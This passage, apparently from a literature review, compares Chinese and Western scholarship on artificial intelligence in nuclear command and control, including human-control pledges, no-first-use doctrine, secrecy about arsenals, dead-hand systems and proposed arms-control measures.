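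Two years later, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, reported that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on protecting nuclear command networks from hackers, but the department was concentrating on intelligence analysis and planning, for which it had used AI in Iran, and on office work. They called China's November 2024 agreement on human control, which they had argued for, "a valuable first step" but thought much work remained.

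### Five nuclear powers compared

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, compared the views of the five recognised nuclear powers for the European Leadership Network, a group of former and current officials and experts. The US State Department paid for the study. Saltini drew on two workshops and on commissioned surveys of writing in four countries. Su and Yuan wrote the Chinese survey, so Saltini's account of China has the same gaps as theirs.

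All five governments valued AI for early warning, communications and advice to commanders, and all feared that a rival would get there first. None accepted fully automated nuclear decisions. They differed on much else, as things stood in 2023:

| | Human role in nuclear decisions | Declared nuclear policy | Openness about AI in nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Officials had not said; experts expected people to decide | No first use | Outsiders mostly had to infer |
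| **France** | People would always have a role | First use possible to protect vital interests | Very little published |
| **Russia** | Valued, but its extent was unclear | First use possible if the state's existence was at risk | No details of AI in nuclear command |
| **United Kingdom** | Political control at all times | First use possible | Open about defence, but said little on this |
| **United States** | A human in the loop | First use possible in extreme circumstances | The most open of the five |

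China's entry in the second column is out of date, since in 2024 Xi endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz lists all five recognized nuclear-weapon states except Russia as having made some such commitment.

In the workshop's simulated crises, many participants set the AI aside and went back to traditional systems. Others accepted its advice when it matched what they already believed, and younger participants tended to trust it more. Automation bias and the trust gap can therefore occur in the same group, which complicates Horowitz's stages.

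Saltini is less convincing on how doctrine shapes the use of AI. She expects countries with a no-first-use policy to concentrate on early warning so that they can retaliate, and countries without one to do the same so that they can act quickly. If both policies lead to the same purchases, nobody can tell from the purchases which policy a country really follows.

### AI itself, or American policy?

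Ding and Jiang write that Washington is "aggressively advancing" military AI to preserve its superiority, and has let it spread from conventional to nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp's account suggests that the claim about nuclear weapons is exaggerated. In 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear power intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought its indirect use, through neighbouring systems, all but certain. These are American judgements, but even if they are right, Ding and Jiang's main fear still holds, because software can hunt for launchers without being part of NC3.

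Li Bin's Brookings essay makes a better case against Washington. Li argues that the United States has long tried to limit the damage China could do in reply to an attack, first with missile defences and submarine tracking and now with satellites that might follow mobile launchers, and that AI is only the latest tool for doing so. Li cites Guo Xiaobing, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, who says that with Golden Dome the United States has for the first time openly directed its strategic missile defence at peer or near-peer rivals. If Washington stopped trying to limit China's ability to retaliate, it would have less reason to build the tracking software.

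Western scholars reply that many of the dangers don't depend on American ambitions. The United States did not cause the Soviet warning system's failure in 1983, and Chinese officers can trust a bad program as easily as American officers can. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals. Even an article on China-US Focus calls the AI race a new driver of military competition between China and the United States.

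Horowitz also looks for causes inside governments. He argues that autocrats often distrust their soldiers, so they may welcome software that puts fewer people between a leader and a launch. In a footnote, he adds that Leninist states such as China may be especially prone to this. Su and Yuan draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same feature of Chinese politics, writing that the Party's complete control over the army may reduce some of the risks. The recent purges make their view less convincing.

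The two explanations are more compatible than they look. Horowitz doesn't list China among the countries that might be tempted to take risks with AI. But if Li is right that China's ability to retaliate is limited and that the United States is weakening it, by Horowitz's reasoning American policy is pushing China toward the uses of AI that Horowitz fears.

Evidence from other rivalries would help separate the causes. If AI produced a nuclear false alarm between India and Pakistan, American superiority could hardly be to blame. For the arms race, the clearest test would be whether China kept building missiles at the same rate after Washington cancelled Golden Dome. If it did, Ding and Jiang's explanation would look much weaker. Chinese records of when and why Beijing approved its new silos would be more direct evidence, but they are secret.

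### Does no first use make AI safer?

Chinese scholars argue that a government that has promised never to use nuclear weapons first can wait out a doubtful warning of attack. Americans often reply that nobody can verify the promise. Saltini reports that China's build-up has led experts to question whether the no-first-use policy will last, and that launch on warning would contradict China's presumed practice of storing warheads apart from missiles in peacetime.

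One reason Horowitz gives for not being alarmed by fast, AI-driven conventional war is that nuclear powers have already planned for losing a conventional war, and their plans for using nuclear weapons often start there. A country that has pledged no first use has officially ruled out that response. If AI-guided conventional weapons began destroying its nuclear launchers, it would have to accept the losses or break its pledge. The pledge therefore eases the pressure created by a false alarm, but not by a real conventional attack on the country's nuclear force.

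Waiting to retaliate also creates a temptation to automate part of the launch process. According to Depp and Scharre, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system used sensors to check whether a nuclear attack had occurred. If it had, and no signal came from senior commanders within a set time, the system would pass launch authority to a fairly junior duty officer. Its designers wanted to let leaders take their time, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. A no-first-use policy is meant to give leaders the same freedom to wait.

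Horowitz thinks governments that fear losing their leaders to a machine-speed attack may be reluctant to give up automatic triggers. Depp and Scharre want the United States to explicitly renounce such "dead hand" systems. Chinese supporters of no first use have good reason to ask Beijing to do the same.

Outsiders could partly test the Chinese argument by watching how China keeps its missiles in peacetime. The argument would be strong if crews stored the warheads separately and used warnings only to send launchers out of their garrisons. But if silo crews regularly practised firing before an attack landed, the no-first-use pledge would no longer give them any extra time.

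### Does secrecy protect the weaker side?

Li gives the best defence of Chinese secrecy. In the 1980s China had so few long-range nuclear weapons that an attack might have destroyed them all. It relied on what Li calls "quantitative ambiguity", keeping the number secret so that an attacker could never be sure of having found them all.

For example, suppose country B has 40 missiles and country A has found 36. If B has published its total, A knows that four would be left after a strike and may trust its defences to stop them. If B has published nothing and A estimates the total at 40 to 100, between four and 64 could be left, and A would be reckless to attack.

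Li admits that ambiguity stopped being enough as American detection improved, and says China turned to mobile launchers and submarines. AI would weaken ambiguity further. If better analysis of satellite images narrowed A's estimate to between 40 and 45, at most nine missiles would be left. AI therefore makes it harder for a weaker country to hide its numbers, and makes the country more anxious to do so.

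Li also has a historical grievance. In the early 1990s China invited American nuclear scientists to its weapons laboratory and test site. Li writes that the United States had offered a return visit to its Nevada test site but went back on the offer. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories began in the mid-1990s and collapsed after a congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs. Americans who ask for more openness seldom start from this history, but it helps explain why Chinese experts expect little in return for being more open.

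Western authors think secrecy encourages rivals to assume the worst. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a country is putting AI into nuclear command could be destabilising. Saltini wants the five powers to publish their plans for managing AI risks in their reports under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Depp and Scharre call the United States "extremely transparent" about its military AI policies, although Shanahan notes that an early draft of the American-led declaration on responsible military AI called for human control over nuclear decisions, while the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

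Both sides would have a better argument if they separated two kinds of secret. Hiding the number and location of missiles protects a small arsenal. Hiding a procedure, such as a rule that two officers must check every warning against a second sensor, gives no protection, and publishing it would reassure a rival without helping it to aim. Procedures are also more relevant to AI. They can still reveal weaknesses if published in too much detail, and Horowitz expects Washington to be cautious as well, because sharing safety methods might make Chinese systems more effective.

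Some Chinese authors also want more openness. One whom Su and Yuan quote complains that China's ambiguous position on autonomous weapons reduces its influence in the talks. Another wants states to make their research on such weapons more transparent and accept strict international supervision.

If China ever publishes its past warhead numbers, historians could compare them with American intelligence estimates from the time. Large overestimates would suggest that Chinese secrecy caused some of the American build-up, while accurate estimates would suggest that the secrecy hid little and did not alarm Washington much.

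### Limits on uses or on weapons?

American proposals mostly concern military conduct. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler favour measures that prevent accidents "without putting unrealistic constraints on military-technological innovation". They want the American and Chinese armed forces to discuss what happens if, for example, two drone ships collide, and to work toward shared standards. Horowitz suggests an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Soviet–American deal on incidents at sea. Under his proposal, countries would tell each other about AI-enabled systems they deploy.

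The case for this approach is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A program that recognises ships can guide a torpedo or help a captain avoid a collision, so banning the program makes little sense. Rules of conduct also cover weapons nobody has invented yet. Horowitz admits that the 1972 agreement only slightly reduced the danger, and that such an agreement would work best in peacetime.

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons with five features instead limits types of weapon, as does Jiang's proposed ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft. Such limits help because outsiders can sometimes see a banned weapon, though not a feature hidden in its software, and because a weapon that nobody has built can't be misused in the panic of a crisis.

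The difference between Chinese and Western scholars is less clear here, because Depp and Scharre proposed nearly the same ban two years before Jiang did. They limited theirs to "recoverable" craft, a definition that Jiang's treaty lacks. Unlike a nuclear missile, a nuclear-armed drone can be sent out before anyone has decided to attack, and its operators may lose contact with it in the meantime. In 2017 an American army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact.

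Horowitz, an American, by contrast, sees a possible benefit in such drones for countries with few nuclear weapons, a description that fits China better than the United States. He therefore offers a reason for China to want the drones that a Chinese scholar wants to ban.

Chinese authors also propose limits on use. One quoted by Su and Yuan wants countries to promise not to use autonomous weapons against nuclear facilities, satellites or critical infrastructure. Another would ban AI from nuclear command altogether. The two literatures therefore differ mostly in emphasis. The gap between governments is larger, since Washington generally opposes limits on what it can build.

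If the two navies adopted an incidents agreement for uncrewed craft and published the number of dangerous encounters each year, a clear fall would support the American approach of setting rules of conduct. A ban on types of weapon would need a different test, such as a trial in which inspectors tried to tell modified drones from ordinary ones.

### Neither side is uniform

Many of these disagreements exist within each literature as well as between the two. Jia and Wang's scepticism about tracking is closer to Horowitz's view than to Ding and Jiang's. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns, much as Qi does, that autonomous weapons and decision aids can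 lead to nuclear war in ways that existing safeguards don't address.

Among the Chinese scholars, Qi is probably the closest to a Western view. Qi's 2021 article begins with both countries' growing reliance on AI and treats each as a source of danger. It also anticipates Horowitz's main theme, the difference between what a technology can do and what people believe it can do. But Qi worries that a false belief about AI could upset the balance between rivals, while Horowitz mainly studies how such beliefs lead a country to misuse its own systems.

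Shanahan, an American, shares Ding and Jiang's fear that AI able to find mobile launchers and missile submarines would weaken a country's confidence in its second strike and encourage both sides to fire first. Like Jiang, he also worries about entanglement, noting that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate nuclear command systems and that many non-nuclear networks feed into them. Pimpale, another American, also thinks a large lead in AI could endanger deterrence.

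Shanahan describes an "adversary" hunting for submarines, and the submarine in the article's photograph is American. The article doesn't discuss how American submarine tracking might affect China's confidence, just as Ding and Jiang don't discuss how China's new silos might affect America's.
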